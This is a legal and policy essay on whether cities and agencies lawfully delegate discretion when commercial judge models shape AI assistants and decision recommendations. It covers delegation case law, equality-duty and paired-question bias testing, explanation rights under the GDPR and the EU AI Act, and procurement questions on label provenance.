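Lawyers disagree about the basis of that decision. *A modest revision of accepted wisdom* reads it as resting on due process, the guarantee of fair treatment by government. The Reason Foundation's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, a brief filed before the Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2025, argues that there is no separate doctrine against private delegation. The basis matters to a city because the constitutional limit on delegating legislative power restrains Congress, while due process also binds states and their cities.

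The private party need not compete with the people it affects. South Carolina charged a 20% tax on admission to any film that the Motion Picture Association of America, a private body of major film producers, had rated X or had not rated. In *Eastern Federal Corporation v. Wasson* (1984), the Supreme Court of South Carolina struck down the tax because the statute gave the association no guidelines and left the ratings to its sole discretion. The association rated films for its own purposes, and the state attached a tax to the result. Commercial judge models seem closer to this case than to that of the coal producers. Their makers train them for customers in general, and a city that let their scores decide hardship claims would be attaching the legal consequence.

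An agency may still use outside help if it keeps the decision itself. In *US Telecom Assn v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recognised three legitimate kinds of help: an agency may make its approval conditional on a related decision by someone else, have an outsider gather facts, or ask an outsider for advice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, had gone further. It had let state commissions decide whether new companies needed access to the established companies' switches, and had left them almost free to define the relevant market. The judges held that federal agencies may not hand decisions to outsiders, public or private, without affirmative evidence that Congress authorised it. They worried that it would be less clear who was accountable and that outsiders might pursue their own goals. Stephenson (2023), in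 *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, credits the opinion with bringing order to an area of law he had found a mess as a young law clerk.

English councils face a similar limit. The Local Government Act 1972, as quoted in *The grounds of challenge*, lets a council act through a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another local authority. A company is not on that list, although ministers can authorise some contracting out under other legislation.

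A model that recommends decisions to caseworkers would count as an adviser under these rules, so using it would be lawful in principle. This holds only if the model's role really is advisory, which depends on how much of the decision is left to it and what the caseworkers do with its recommendations.

### Who was meant to set the norm

The EU's main case on delegation is *Meroni*, decided in 1958. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had left two private-law bodies in Brussels to run much of a scrap-metal scheme. When the steel company Meroni failed to pay the contribution these bodies requested, the High Authority issued two enforceable decisions ordering payment, and the Court of Justice annulled both (Patrin, 2021). The Court distinguished carrying out a defined task from exercising discretion. Delegating discretion replaces the delegator's choices with the delegate's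 and so "brings about an actual transfer of responsibility" (judgment quoted in Patrin, 2021).

Deciding whether a claimant's illness excuses a late appeal calls for discretion, unlike checking whether the appeal form has a signature, which is a defined task. A judge model that labels thousands of draft decisions on late appeals is exercising that discretion unless its rubric spells out which excuses count.

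The Court has since allowed more delegation to EU agencies. In 2014 it upheld powers of the European Securities and Markets Authority. *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014) explains that the Court distinguished *Meroni* because the bodies in that case were private, whereas the EU legislature had created the securities authority. A company that makes a judge model can't rely on that distinction. However, *Meroni* governs EU institutions. A city in Poland or Germany answers mainly to its own national law on delegation, for which *Meroni* is at most a persuasive guide.

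The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, and a private non-profit company produces the forecasts from which the FCC sets the rate. Challengers argued, among other things, that the FCC had given the company the power to set the rate. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. The company adds up revenue forecasts and estimates costs under rules that already fix who qualifies for help and how to calculate it. It "may not make policy", and it must ask the FCC what to do when a rule is unclear or doesn't cover a situation.

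A judge model returns a score even when the rubric doesn't cover the point, instead of referring the question back to the city. To get closer to the FCC's arrangement, a city could look for pairs on which the rubric gives no clear answer, such as those where a second judge reaches the opposite verdict, and have its own staff decide them. That would take time, but on contested questions it is probably the most direct way to keep the judge within a defined task.

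In decision 2018-765 DC, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a 2018 law that allowed public bodies to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. Its challengers argued that officials would give up their judgment and that self-learning algorithms would end up creating their own rules. The Council upheld the law because it covered only algorithms that apply rules and criteria the responsible body has defined in advance, and because it included several safeguards. The body must disclose that it used an algorithm and explain its main features on request. A person can ask for a review, in which the body may not rely on the algorithm alone. The algorithm can't use sensitive data, including health data, which seems to exclude many disability claims. If the body can't disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret, it can't let the algorithm decide alone.

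The Council also ruled that a public body may not base an individual decision solely on a self-learning algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation. A language model with fixed weights doesn't revise itself in use, so it might meet that requirement. It is harder to see how it meets the earlier one, since the public body did not define the criteria the model absorbed from a supplier's labels. Compliance is also in doubt if the supplier replaces the model behind a paid service, because the rules may then change without the public body validating them. These limits don't apply to an assistant that only explains how to appeal, because the ruling concerns decisions made by an algorithm alone.

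### Keeping and using the final say

English judges worked out their position on delegation in a long dispute over film censorship. Councils licensed cinemas, originally for safety, and began using that power to control what people could see. In 1921 the courts rejected an attempt to give all the censoring to the British Board of Film Censors, a private body with links to the film trade. A few years later they accepted a version in which the council could review the board's decisions. *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare* (Willis, 1943) shows how little the wording had to change. A condition banning films without the board's certificate was delegation unless it included a rider reserving power to the council.

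In *Regina v. Greater London Council, Ex parte Blackburn* (1976), two residents argued before the Court of Appeal that the council's right of review was normally inoperative. The board had seen 417 feature films the year before, passed 400 and refused 17, five of which it later passed after cuts. Lord Denning accepted that in practice the board did the censoring. He found this lawful because the council could accept or reject the board's views, and had to exercise its own judgment if an exhibitor or a member of the public brought a film before it. It had done so in this case, licensing a film that the board had refused. The council still lost because its own rules used the wrong legal test of obscenity, so keeping the final say does not protect a public body whose norm is unlawful.

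American judges have differed over officials who approve everything. The D.C. Circuit warned in 2004 that an agency may not "merely rubber-stamp decisions made by others", and that vaguely claiming a power to review those decisions is not enough. The challengers in 2025 made the same complaint about the FCC, which rarely changed the company's forecasts. The US Supreme Court found it enough that the forecasts could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

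The later ruling concerned the Constitution and the earlier one concerned what Congress had authorised the agency to do, so an arrangement could satisfy the later ruling and still violate the earlier one. The 2025 opinion also offered innocent explanations for the lack of changes, such as informal discussion beforehand and a task so narrow that it left little to dispute. These explain unchanged cost forecasts much better than they explain why a caseworker accepts every draft refusal of a hardship payment. But the Court's ruling didn't depend on them, so a city's lawyer could fairly rely on the ruling's wording.

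Under English law, the caseworker's habits could also amount to fettering of discretion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, the House of Lords accepted that a ministry could have a policy of refusing grants for cheap items, as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say. A caseworker whose manager allows changes to the model's draft only to correct factual errors can't act on a new argument. This would be true even if the city had written every preference label itself, so replacing the commercial model that supplied the labels would not cure the breach.

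Keeping the final say is harder with a chatbot than with a film. A council could watch a disputed film and then decide, but nobody at the city reads the chatbot's answer before the resident does, and by the time she complains, the deadline for an appeal may have passed. Officials therefore have to approve the rubric, check a sample of the labels and test the trained model before launch. A city that bought a finished service can't approve the rubric or check the labels, but it can still test the model before launch and switch the service off later.

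### The comparison with private technical standards

Governments already rely on norms that private organisations write, and technical standards are probably the closest precedent for a commercial judge. EU product laws set broad safety requirements, and official European standards organisations such as CEN and CENELEC supply the detail. If a manufacturer follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's official journal, its product is presumed to meet the law.

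Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that publishes legal materials, and a second organisation asked the Commission for four such standards, and the Commission refused. The Court of Justice annulled that refusal in March 2024 in case C-588/21 P. It treated the standards as part of EU law because of their legal effects, and found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stresses that the ruling did not question copyright in the standards. The standards bodies have an obvious interest in that point, but it doesn't conflict with the duty to disclose.

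If a supplier's rubric determined who qualified for a payment, the same reasoning would make commercial confidentiality a weak reason for hiding it. Claimants could read the criterion without the supplier losing its copyright. This is an argument by analogy, because rubrics do not appear in an official journal and create no legal presumption.

The comparison is less helpful to a city that wants to justify relying on the judge. A ministry can read a standard before adopting it, and a manufacturer can find the clause that affects its product and often show that another design is just as safe. Even if a judge model's weights are published, a claimant can't tell from them how the judge will treat her late appeal. A version that the city has fixed and tested is somewhat more like a standard, but a service that the supplier updates at will is more like South Carolina's film tax, which depended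 on whatever ratings the association chose to give in future.

### Whether a rubric is a rule

The US Administrative Procedure Act usually requires federal agencies to publish a proposed binding rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it, a procedure called notice and comment. The Act defines a rule broadly enough to cover most general statements of an agency's future policy. But its notice-and-comment requirement exempts interpretations of existing law, general policy statements, rules of internal procedure, and matters relating to benefits and contracts. Other statutes or an agency's own commitments sometimes require comment on benefits and contracts anyway.

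A charter that Anthropic or OpenAI writes for its own products doesn't become a rule merely because an agency buys the model, since the charter is not the agency's statement. That changes if the agency adopts the text as its own. Suppose a federal benefits agency wrote a rubric that excused a late appeal for illness only with a doctor's letter, trained a model on labels based on that rubric, and let the model reject appeals. The rubric would then bind claimants as firmly as a published regulation, and it would probably still be a rule even if the agency called it a technical document. If staff only consulted the model and could still accept other evidence, the agency could more plausibly describe the rubric as guidance.

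No court seems to have decided either case. The awkward case is an agency that writes no rubric on the point and inherits the norm from a commercial judge model. The agency has made no statement to comment on, yet claimants may get the same consistent answer. It could avoid the problem by writing the criterion down, and could then invite comments for legitimacy even where the law doesn't require them. A city would have to look to state law, because the federal Act doesn't cover it.

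### The objection that all software contains choices

A supplier might reply that this argument would also count against software that public bodies already use. Payroll programs round figures, online forms limit the reasons people can give, and search engines rank official pages by methods that no council has approved. People don't generally think a city gives away its powers when it buys a spreadsheet. Caseworkers also bring unwritten values to their work, and the law doesn't require them to list those values.

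The objection is right about most uses of a commercial judge model. Labelling answers for grammar, format or agreement with an official leaflet involves few choices that a legislature meant a public body to make. The objection is also right that ordinary software can embed important norms, but an auditor can list a benefit calculator's rules on rounding and dates, compare them with the statute, and have the supplier correct them. Nobody can list the norms a judge model applies to late appeals, because nobody wrote them down and new ones emerge with each new kind of case. The caseworker's discretion was given to her by law, and her manager can question her about how she used it.

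Developers of search ranking systems, like those of judge models, didn't list every choice built into them. A judge model therefore differs from other software in degree, and measuring its leaning can reduce that difference. If a city keeps the judge after a panel test has revealed its leaning, the city has adopted that norm as its own.

### The city assistant and the university model

The assistant that answers a resident's question about her benefit only informs her. She decides whether to appeal and the tribunal decides whether she wins, so the city has probably delegated nothing, even if a commercial model preferred the draft that encouraged her to appeal. That could change if a statute required the city to advise claimants, because choosing what to emphasise would then be part of a public function. The city also has an interest in the outcome because it cut the benefit, so an assistant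 that discouraged appeals would be open to challenge whoever had written its labels, much as the London council lost over its own test of obscenity.

Suppose the city then uses the same model to recommend which late appeals to accept. The model then influences how officials use discretion that the law gave to the city. This is defensible if the city has written down what counts as a good excuse, and if caseworkers can depart from the recommendation and sometimes do. If the model accepts or rejects late appeals by itself, the city needs legal authority for automated decisions as well as its own criteria. A right to complain afterwards would help, but it would not by itself show that the city had set the norm. In both cases, the city must also give reasons and treat people equally.

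A state university that trains a model for language research is in a much easier position. Although it is a public body, delegation and fettering don't arise even if it uses a commercial judge for every label, because it isn't deciding anyone's rights and no statute requires it to settle how an assistant should talk about appeals. Both issues would arise if the university used the model to rank applicants under its legal powers over admissions. If a city downloads the research model to recommend decisions on hardship payments, the city has to answer the three questions itself, because a company's model still chose the labels, even though the university is public.

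## Giving reasons and showing equal treatment to the people affected

A city can stay within its powers and still treat residents unequally. Suppose the city cuts a woman's benefit. She asks the city's AI assistant whether to appeal, and mentions that she speaks Turkish at home. The assistant gives her a cautious answer, and she lets the deadline pass. Later she learns that it encouraged a neighbour with much the same case to file at once. She complains that the assistant discourages people like her from appealing.

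To answer her, the city has to show three things, each from its own records: what the assistant told her, whether it tends to answer differently when people mention another language, and whether officials checked for such differences before launch. The city probably doesn't owe her reasons for the advice itself, because a duty to give reasons usually applies to decisions, and the assistant didn't make one. If a caseworker then refuses her late appeal on a model's recommendation, the city will generally owe her reasons for the refusal.

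| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation, with its date | What she asked and what the assistant told her | Why the model gave that answer |
| Model version, system prompt, settings and retrieved documents | How the same system answers if the city asks her question again | Whether other residents get different answers |
| Tests with paired questions | Whether answers change with the resident's group | Whether her own answer would have changed |
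| Rubric and preference labels | Which kind of answer the training rewarded | How much of that reached the assistant |
| Equality assessment dated before launch | That officials considered the risk in time | Whether the assistant treats people equally |

The city has to save the first two at the time, because once a supplier replaces the model behind a paid service, nobody can rerun her question on the model that answered it. Asking the assistant to explain the answer later can't replace these records, because the explanation would be new text, not a record of what produced the answer.

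### Blaming the supplier or the model

The city may reply that it doesn't know how the supplier's model learned to give advice, because the supplier keeps that secret. In Britain this reply would probably fail. In the leading case, the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), South Wales Police had used live facial recognition software from NEC to compare faces in crowds with a watchlist. Edward Bridges argued that the police had never checked whether the software misidentified women or people from ethnic minorities more often.

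The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, and the judges held that the police had not met this duty. A witness for the supplier had described the training data in general terms but said its exact make-up was commercially sensitive. The judges thought withholding the details might be understandable, but it did not excuse the police from a duty they could not delegate.

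The police had two other answers, and a city might try both. The first was that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The judges noted that people also misidentify faces, and that the check could not show whether the software was biased. The second was that an officer had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and had seen no bias. But his figures covered only people who had triggered an alert. The police deleted everyone else's data almost at once to protect privacy, so nobody could compare error rates across the whole crowd. A city's complaints file has a similar gap, because residents whom an assistant has discouraged are probably among the least likely to complain.

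*Bridges* applies better to a chatbot than the other cases discussed here, because the equality duty covers all of a public authority's functions, and running an advice service is very likely one of them. The duty covers pilots and is ongoing, so a city would have to reassess the chatbot when the supplier changes the model.

The case has limits, though. The duty concerns the process, not the outcome, and requires only reasonable steps. The court found no actual bias, and the remedy was a declaration. The duty also covers only listed characteristics such as race, sex and disability. The list does not include being poor, being badly advised or speaking Turkish, although speaking Turkish is closely tied to ethnic and national origins, which the Act treats as part of race.

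An expert in the case said that checking for bias required at least a count of the faces in the training data by sex and race. Preference labels usually can't be counted this way, because they seldom include information about the person asking. But the judges criticised the police for never having satisfied themselves about the software "either directly or by way of independent verification". A city that can't see the labels can still test the assistant's answers, which seems to fit the judges' wording.

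The city might instead say that the model, rather than the city, chose the answer. In May 2026, a federal judge in New York rejected a version of this defence in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), a case about the cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants. An official from the Department of Government Efficiency had pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining the term. ChatGPT flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and a grant to a museum of metalwork. Officials cancelled 1,057 grants on the basis of such classifications.

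The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the sorting. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" because officials had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant that the official had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT. She also found that the government had violated equal protection. In hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's short written rationale rested solely on the project's concern with a particular race, sex or other protected trait, and the official had never told it to avoid relying on such traits.

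A city that selects an assistant and writes its system prompt bears much the same responsibility as the federal officials, but the evidence would be weaker. ChatGPT's rationales counted as the government's reasons because officials adopted them, and the official who ran the prompts defended several under oath. Nobody at the city read a preference label before the assistant answered the resident. The federal officials also set out to find projects of a certain kind, while a city that inherits a lean from its model does not intend it. That matters because, under American constitutional law, a neutral policy with unequal effects violates equal protection only if it has a discriminatory purpose. The decision also comes from a trial court, so other judges need not follow it.

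### Questions that differ only in who is asking

The most direct evidence on the resident's complaint comes from paired questions. The city writes a realistic question about an appeal, makes a second version that differs only in the sentence about speaking Turkish at home, and sends both to the assistant. It repeats this with many questions. People who can't see which version produced each answer then classify the answers as cautious or encouraging.

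Lawyers have used this method for decades, with people instead of prompts. In American housing cases, a black tester and a white tester ask a landlord about the same flats and compare what he tells them. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court let a black tester sue over false information about vacancies even though she did not intend to rent. That case, like the resident's complaint, was about what someone told an enquirer, not a formal decision.

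Suppose the city tests 400 pairs. Both versions get a cautious answer in 125 pairs and an encouraging one in 175. In the other 100 pairs the answers differ, with the version that mentions Turkish getting the cautious answer 65 times and the other version getting it 35 times. If the mention made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 300 tests. The assistant gives cautious answers to 47.5% of the versions that mention Turkish and 40% of the others. Among 10,000 Turkish-speaking residents who ask about appeals, that difference would mean about 750 extra cautious answers.

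The calculation assumes 400 separate questions. If the city asks twenty questions twenty times each, it learns a lot about those twenty but much less about appeals in general.

The city can learn little from the same figures about what happened to the woman who complained. The version mentioning Turkish received 190 cautious answers and the other version received 160. If mentioning Turkish only ever makes answers more cautious, it accounts for 30 of the 190, or about one in six. So the city has good evidence that its assistant treats the groups differently, but the odds are about five to one that she would have received the cautious answer anyway.

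The city can test her complaint by putting her question to the saved version of the system, a hundred times as she wrote it and a hundred times without the mention of Turkish. If the assistant is cautious 90 times in the first set and 20 times in the second, her complaint looks very strong. Even then, the test shows only how the system usually treats her question. Answers vary between runs, so it can't prove that mentioning Turkish changed the one she received.

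A few things can spoil the test or limit what it proves:

- **Some differences are legitimate.** If someone mentions a disability, the assistant may be right to tell her about extra support. Lawyers should decide which differences are acceptable before anyone sees the answers.
- **People rarely announce their group.** A model may respond to spelling, a name or a neighbourhood, so the city needs pairs that vary these too. Turkish speakers should write some of them, including versions in Turkish.
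- **Identical answers can have unequal effects.** If the assistant is cautious with everyone, residents who can afford an adviser may appeal anyway while others give up. Paired questions can't detect this, so the city would have to follow up with people who used the service.

Because the test uses invented residents, the city can run it without collecting anyone's ethnicity or health data. This largely avoids the problem faced by the Welsh police, who had protected people's privacy by deleting the figures needed to check for bias.

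Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, ask how courts should divide the burden of testing an algorithm between the government and the person affected, and see *Bridges* as directly confronting that question. People affected by a public chatbot can do some of the testing themselves. Bridges had no way to run the police software on a thousand faces, but a welfare charity can send a thousand questions to a city website. Under British and EU discrimination law, if a claimant proves facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must show that it did not discriminate. A careful paired test seems well suited to proving such facts, although no court appears to have ruled on one involving a language model. A city that has never run its own test would then have no evidence for its defence.

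A city might fairly object that it has never tested its counter staff this way, and that some of them surely discourage people too. A slightly uneven assistant may still be fairer than the staff it relieves, but the city can only argue this if it has measured both. Testing the assistant is far cheaper than testing the staff, and any correction reaches every resident at once.

### What the labels can add

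Once a paired test finds a difference, preference labels may help explain where it came from. If the city has the judge model, it can run it on the same two drafts under both versions of the question. It can also search the training set for prompts that mention a foreign language or country of origin. If the judge picked the cautious draft for 60% of those prompts and for 45% of comparable ones, the training pushed the assistant towards the unequal treatment the resident complains about.

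That is evidence of a tendency, but it can't explain any single answer. Many labels, the pretraining text, example answers and the system prompt all shaped the sentence she read. To attribute the difference to the judge, the city would need a second copy of the model trained with another judge's labels, as in the experiments on hidden preferences. Some judge models write a critique along with the score, but the critique is of a training draft that answered someone else's question or an invented one.

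Even-handed labels don't prove that the assistant treats residents equally. The training set may contain almost no prompts that mention a resident's background, in which case the labels aren't evidence either way. The assistant might also have learned to treat residents differently before any labelling began. So if the labels look even-handed but the paired test shows a gap, the city should rely on the paired test.

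The labels may matter more as evidence about the officials. Suppose the city had labels with an obvious lean, or a report describing one, and launched the assistant without looking further. Under a duty like the one in *Bridges*, those records would be strong evidence that nobody gave the risk proper thought. A city that never received the labels can't have overlooked a pattern in them, but it still has to explain why it didn't test the assistant.

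### Reasons when a model influences a decision

The law requires more once the model helps decide whether to accept the resident's late appeal. Perhaps the broadest duty of disclosure comes from *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a ruling by the Raad van State, the Netherlands' highest general administrative court, on permits for farms near protected peatland. The authorities had to use government software called AERIUS to calculate the farms' nitrogen pollution. The judges warned that the people affected might face a "black box" and be at a disadvantage in court. They required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the system in full, in good time and without being asked, so that others could check and dispute them.

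The government had already put 190 factsheets online. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, lists what the court still found missing, including the calculations behind an exemption for very small amounts of pollution and the basis for assumptions about how many farms would close. He places the ruling in a line of cases, including one from 2015 in which the same court rejected a minister's suggestion that objectors to a road scheme could make an appointment to see the noise data.

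A city that uses a model to recommend decisions on late appeals could publish its rubric, the name and version of the judge model, its rule for discarding close pairs, and its test results. These are the kinds of choices and data the Dutch judges had in mind. The ministers could fill the gaps in the factsheets because people had made the missing assumptions, but nobody can write down why a judge model gave one excuse an 8 and another a 6. Publishing a million labels would disclose more but would hardly help the claimant dispute a refusal. The court also worded the duty for the case before it, which was about permits that people could challenge in court, so the duty doesn't clearly apply to an assistant that only gives advice.

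The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone, and entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman who failed to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA reported on her to the lender. SCHUFA told her the score but would not disclose the factors behind it or their weights, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case reasoned that if only the lender counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

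The EU judges closed the gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. If a supplier's model scores late appeals and caseworkers nearly always follow the score, the city and the supplier probably can't avoid explaining it by each saying the other is responsible. The ruling doesn't extend to the preference labels behind the model, because a judge model's scores rate draft answers, not the claimant. It also fits the advice assistant poorly, because the assistant's answer guides the resident's own decision, whereas SCHUFA's score guided a lender's decision about the woman.

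In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The credit agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores for comparison.

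The EU judges took the more practical view that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula alone would not provide one, but they suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A supplier that invokes a trade secret must still show the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then assesses it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

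The suggestion about different data suits a language model well. The city can rerun a late appeal with a doctor's letter added and see whether the recommendation changes, even though nobody can extract a list of weighted factors from the model. If it does change, the city can tell the claimant that the letter would probably have made the difference. This requires the saved model version and several repetitions, but not the preference labels. The rerun doesn't show whether the city was right to treat a doctor's letter as decisive. To judge that, the claimant needs a criterion that the city has written down and can defend.

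Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 86 will give people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of systems in most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be based solely on automated processing, so it could cover a decision that a caseworker makes after considering a system's recommendation. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

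Article 27 applies earlier, requiring a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment describes how officials will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it may affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It also covers who will oversee the system and what happens if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body reports the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when these facts change. Article 27 doesn't mention preference labels or judge models, but a lean found in a paired test belongs under the risks to particular groups.

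Both articles apply only to systems on the list of high-risk uses, which includes those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A model that recommends whether to hear a late appeal about such a benefit is probably covered. An assistant that only explains how to appeal probably isn't, so Article 86 wouldn't help the woman who complained about its advice. A city could still use Article 27's headings to assess the assistant voluntarily. In Britain, this would also help the city show that it had considered equality before launch.

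If the supplier won't disclose enough for the public body to give reasons or show equal treatment, the body may have to stop using the system for decisions. Houston's school district rated its teachers with scores that a private company, SAS, calculated from pupils' test results, and low scores could cost teachers their jobs. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, and the district did not check the scores itself. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its method, reasoning that if a policy of deciding by secret scores violates due process, the remedy is to end the policy. The teachers lost their other claims, including one for equal protection, and the parties settled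 before trial.

The ruling protected teachers because they had a property interest in their jobs, and a claimant usually has a comparable interest in a benefit she already receives. Nobody has such an interest in receiving encouraging advice, so the ruling is of little use to the woman who used the assistant. The court also assumed that the company could have explained the scores if it had wanted to. A supplier whose model was trained on a commercial model's preference labels might disclose all its files and still be unable to explain why its model recommended refusing a particular late appeal. The caseworker then has to decide the appeal herself using the city's written criteria, and give those criteria as her reasons.

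## Writing label provenance into a contract

A city that wants label provenance, the record of who or what wrote the prompts, answers, rubric and labels used in training, has to ask for it before it signs the contract. A supplier has most reason to answer questions about training while it is still competing for the work. After signing, it owes the city only what the contract requires.

The US federal government has unusually detailed rules on the values of the models it buys. Those rules don't bind states or cities, which are buying AI too. Frazier and Reddie mention Poppy, an assistant for California's state employees, and a Los Angeles court that uses AI for summaries and drafting. A city can still borrow the federal wording, but its drafters were worried about political slant and data security rather than preference labels.

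### Stating the need

Before inviting bids, the city writes a needs statement describing what it wants. For the benefits assistant, the statement should record that residents will ask whether to appeal, that informed people disagree about how strongly to encourage them, and that the city will decide how the assistant handles the question. Without that last point, a bidder can fairly treat the model's existing behavior as part of the product. The statement should also specify whether the city wants a finished service or an adapted model, because the city can choose the judge model and write the rubric only if the model is adapted.

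The president has already written part of this statement for federal agencies. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", issued in July 2025, sets two principles for language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memo M-26-04 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), restates both. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from "intentionally encod[ing] partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's output unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

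A supplier could follow either principle without revealing the judge model. The word "intentionally" even gives suppliers a reason not to measure the judge's leanings, because a developer that picked its judge on price and never checked can say it encoded nothing on purpose. That would be harder to argue if the developer had measured a lean and kept the judge anyway.

### Asking bidders

OMB's memo turns the principles into contract requirements for nearly every language model an agency buys. It excludes national security systems. Agencies also need not apply it to models they get under a free open-source licence, though they should still check those models before using them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

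The memo has two levels of disclosure. Every invitation to bid must request the developer's acceptable use policy; a summary card for the model, system or data; user guides; and a way to report answers that violate the principles. A summary card often outlines the training process, so it might name a judge model, but OMB doesn't require it to.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, and OMB suggests that models facing the public may do so. This second level has a heading for pretraining and post-training, the latter being the stage at which developers use example answers and preference labels. The items under it are:

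- steps that affected how factual the answers are
- system prompts
- the kinds of output that filters restrict
- adversarial testing for bias
- any training or development outside the United States, with the activity and the country
- any changes made to comply with another government's rules

Agencies can also request the results and methods of the supplier's bias tests, and details of any fine-tuning or filters that a reseller added.

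The item on factual answers comes closest to covering the labels. If a judge model scored training answers for accuracy, a supplier who replied fully would probably mention it. The supplier could leave out a judge that scored usefulness or tone, even though those scores are the most likely to differ between the two appeal drafts. The items are only examples, so an official could add a question about judge models if it bears on the two principles.

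Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism applies especially to labels, because a supplier could test its assistant with the same judge that labelled the training data.

The Pentagon's guidance of 20 October 2026 follows the same approach. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates: a memo in which the office that needs the model selects the disclosures, wording that tells bidders what to submit, and wording for the contract. Complying with the two principles is mandatory, but offices can tailor the templates to the risk. An office using them would learn of a judge model if it thought to ask about one, though according to the guidance, a contractor further from the model's developer will usually know less.

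European buyers may be able to start from existing documents. Under the EU AI Act, makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content on a template from the European Commission. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and makers of older ones have until August 2027. The summary covers every stage of training, including alignment. In the part on synthetic data, the maker states whether it trained on AI-generated data and names any models on the market that generated it. This is the public document most likely to name a commercial judge, but a maker could argue that a judge that only scored someone else's answers generated no training content.

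The Act also requires makers to give companies that build on their models some information about the type and provenance of the training data, although most open-source models are exempt. Regulators can get more detail. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice covers how the maker annotated its data and which models generated synthetic data. A city has no right to the regulators' version, but it can ask a bidder for a copy. A maker that signed the code should already have filled in the form, so providing a copy takes little effort.

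British guidance is less specific. The government's 2020 guidelines on buying AI advise public bodies to describe the problem instead of prescribing a solution, and to avoid black-box systems and dependence on one supplier. A later procurement policy note offers optional questions about whether bidders used AI to write their bids or will use it to deliver the service. A supplier could answer these questions truthfully without revealing who or what labelled its training data.

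For the benefits assistant, the city could put these questions to every bidder:

1. After pretraining, did any model write, score, compare or criticise answers used in training? Name each model, its version and its maker.
2. What rubric or charter did it apply, and may our officials read it?
3. Which labels did people write, and how did you recruit and instruct them?
4. What rule decided which pairs of answers you kept?
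5. Which of these replies rest on your own records, and what have you been unable to find out?

The first question covers example answers as well as labels because Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers shaped a model's stances more than the usual preference labels did. The last question matters most for resellers. A bidder that admits it doesn't know which judge a model's maker used gives the city useful information, and its reply shouldn't score lower than a confident guess.

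Another model may have helped train the judge, so the questions could go back indefinitely. Stopping after one step seems reasonable, because once the city knows the judge's name and version, it can often test the judge directly. The city will learn more about appeals from those tests than from knowing which models helped train the judge.

### Award criteria

EU procurement law lets a buyer score how a supplier made a product, even if the method leaves no trace in the product, as long as the criterion relates to the purchase. British law also requires criteria to relate to the contract and to be clear and measurable. Under the British rule, a buyer should be able to score whether a supplier names the judge model and supplies its rubric, but could not score whether the supplier "shares our values".

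The weight a city gives to label records determines how much extra it will pay for them. Suppose it awards 40 points for price, in proportion to the lowest bid, 50 for quality and 10 for complete label records. Two bids are equally good, but the $400,000 one has no records and the more expensive one has them all. The more expensive bid wins at anything up to about $533,000, where its 30 points for price and 10 for records match the cheaper bid's 40 for price. With only 3 points for records, the limit falls to about $432,000. Requiring the records would remove the need to choose a weight, but it could leave a small city with no bidders.

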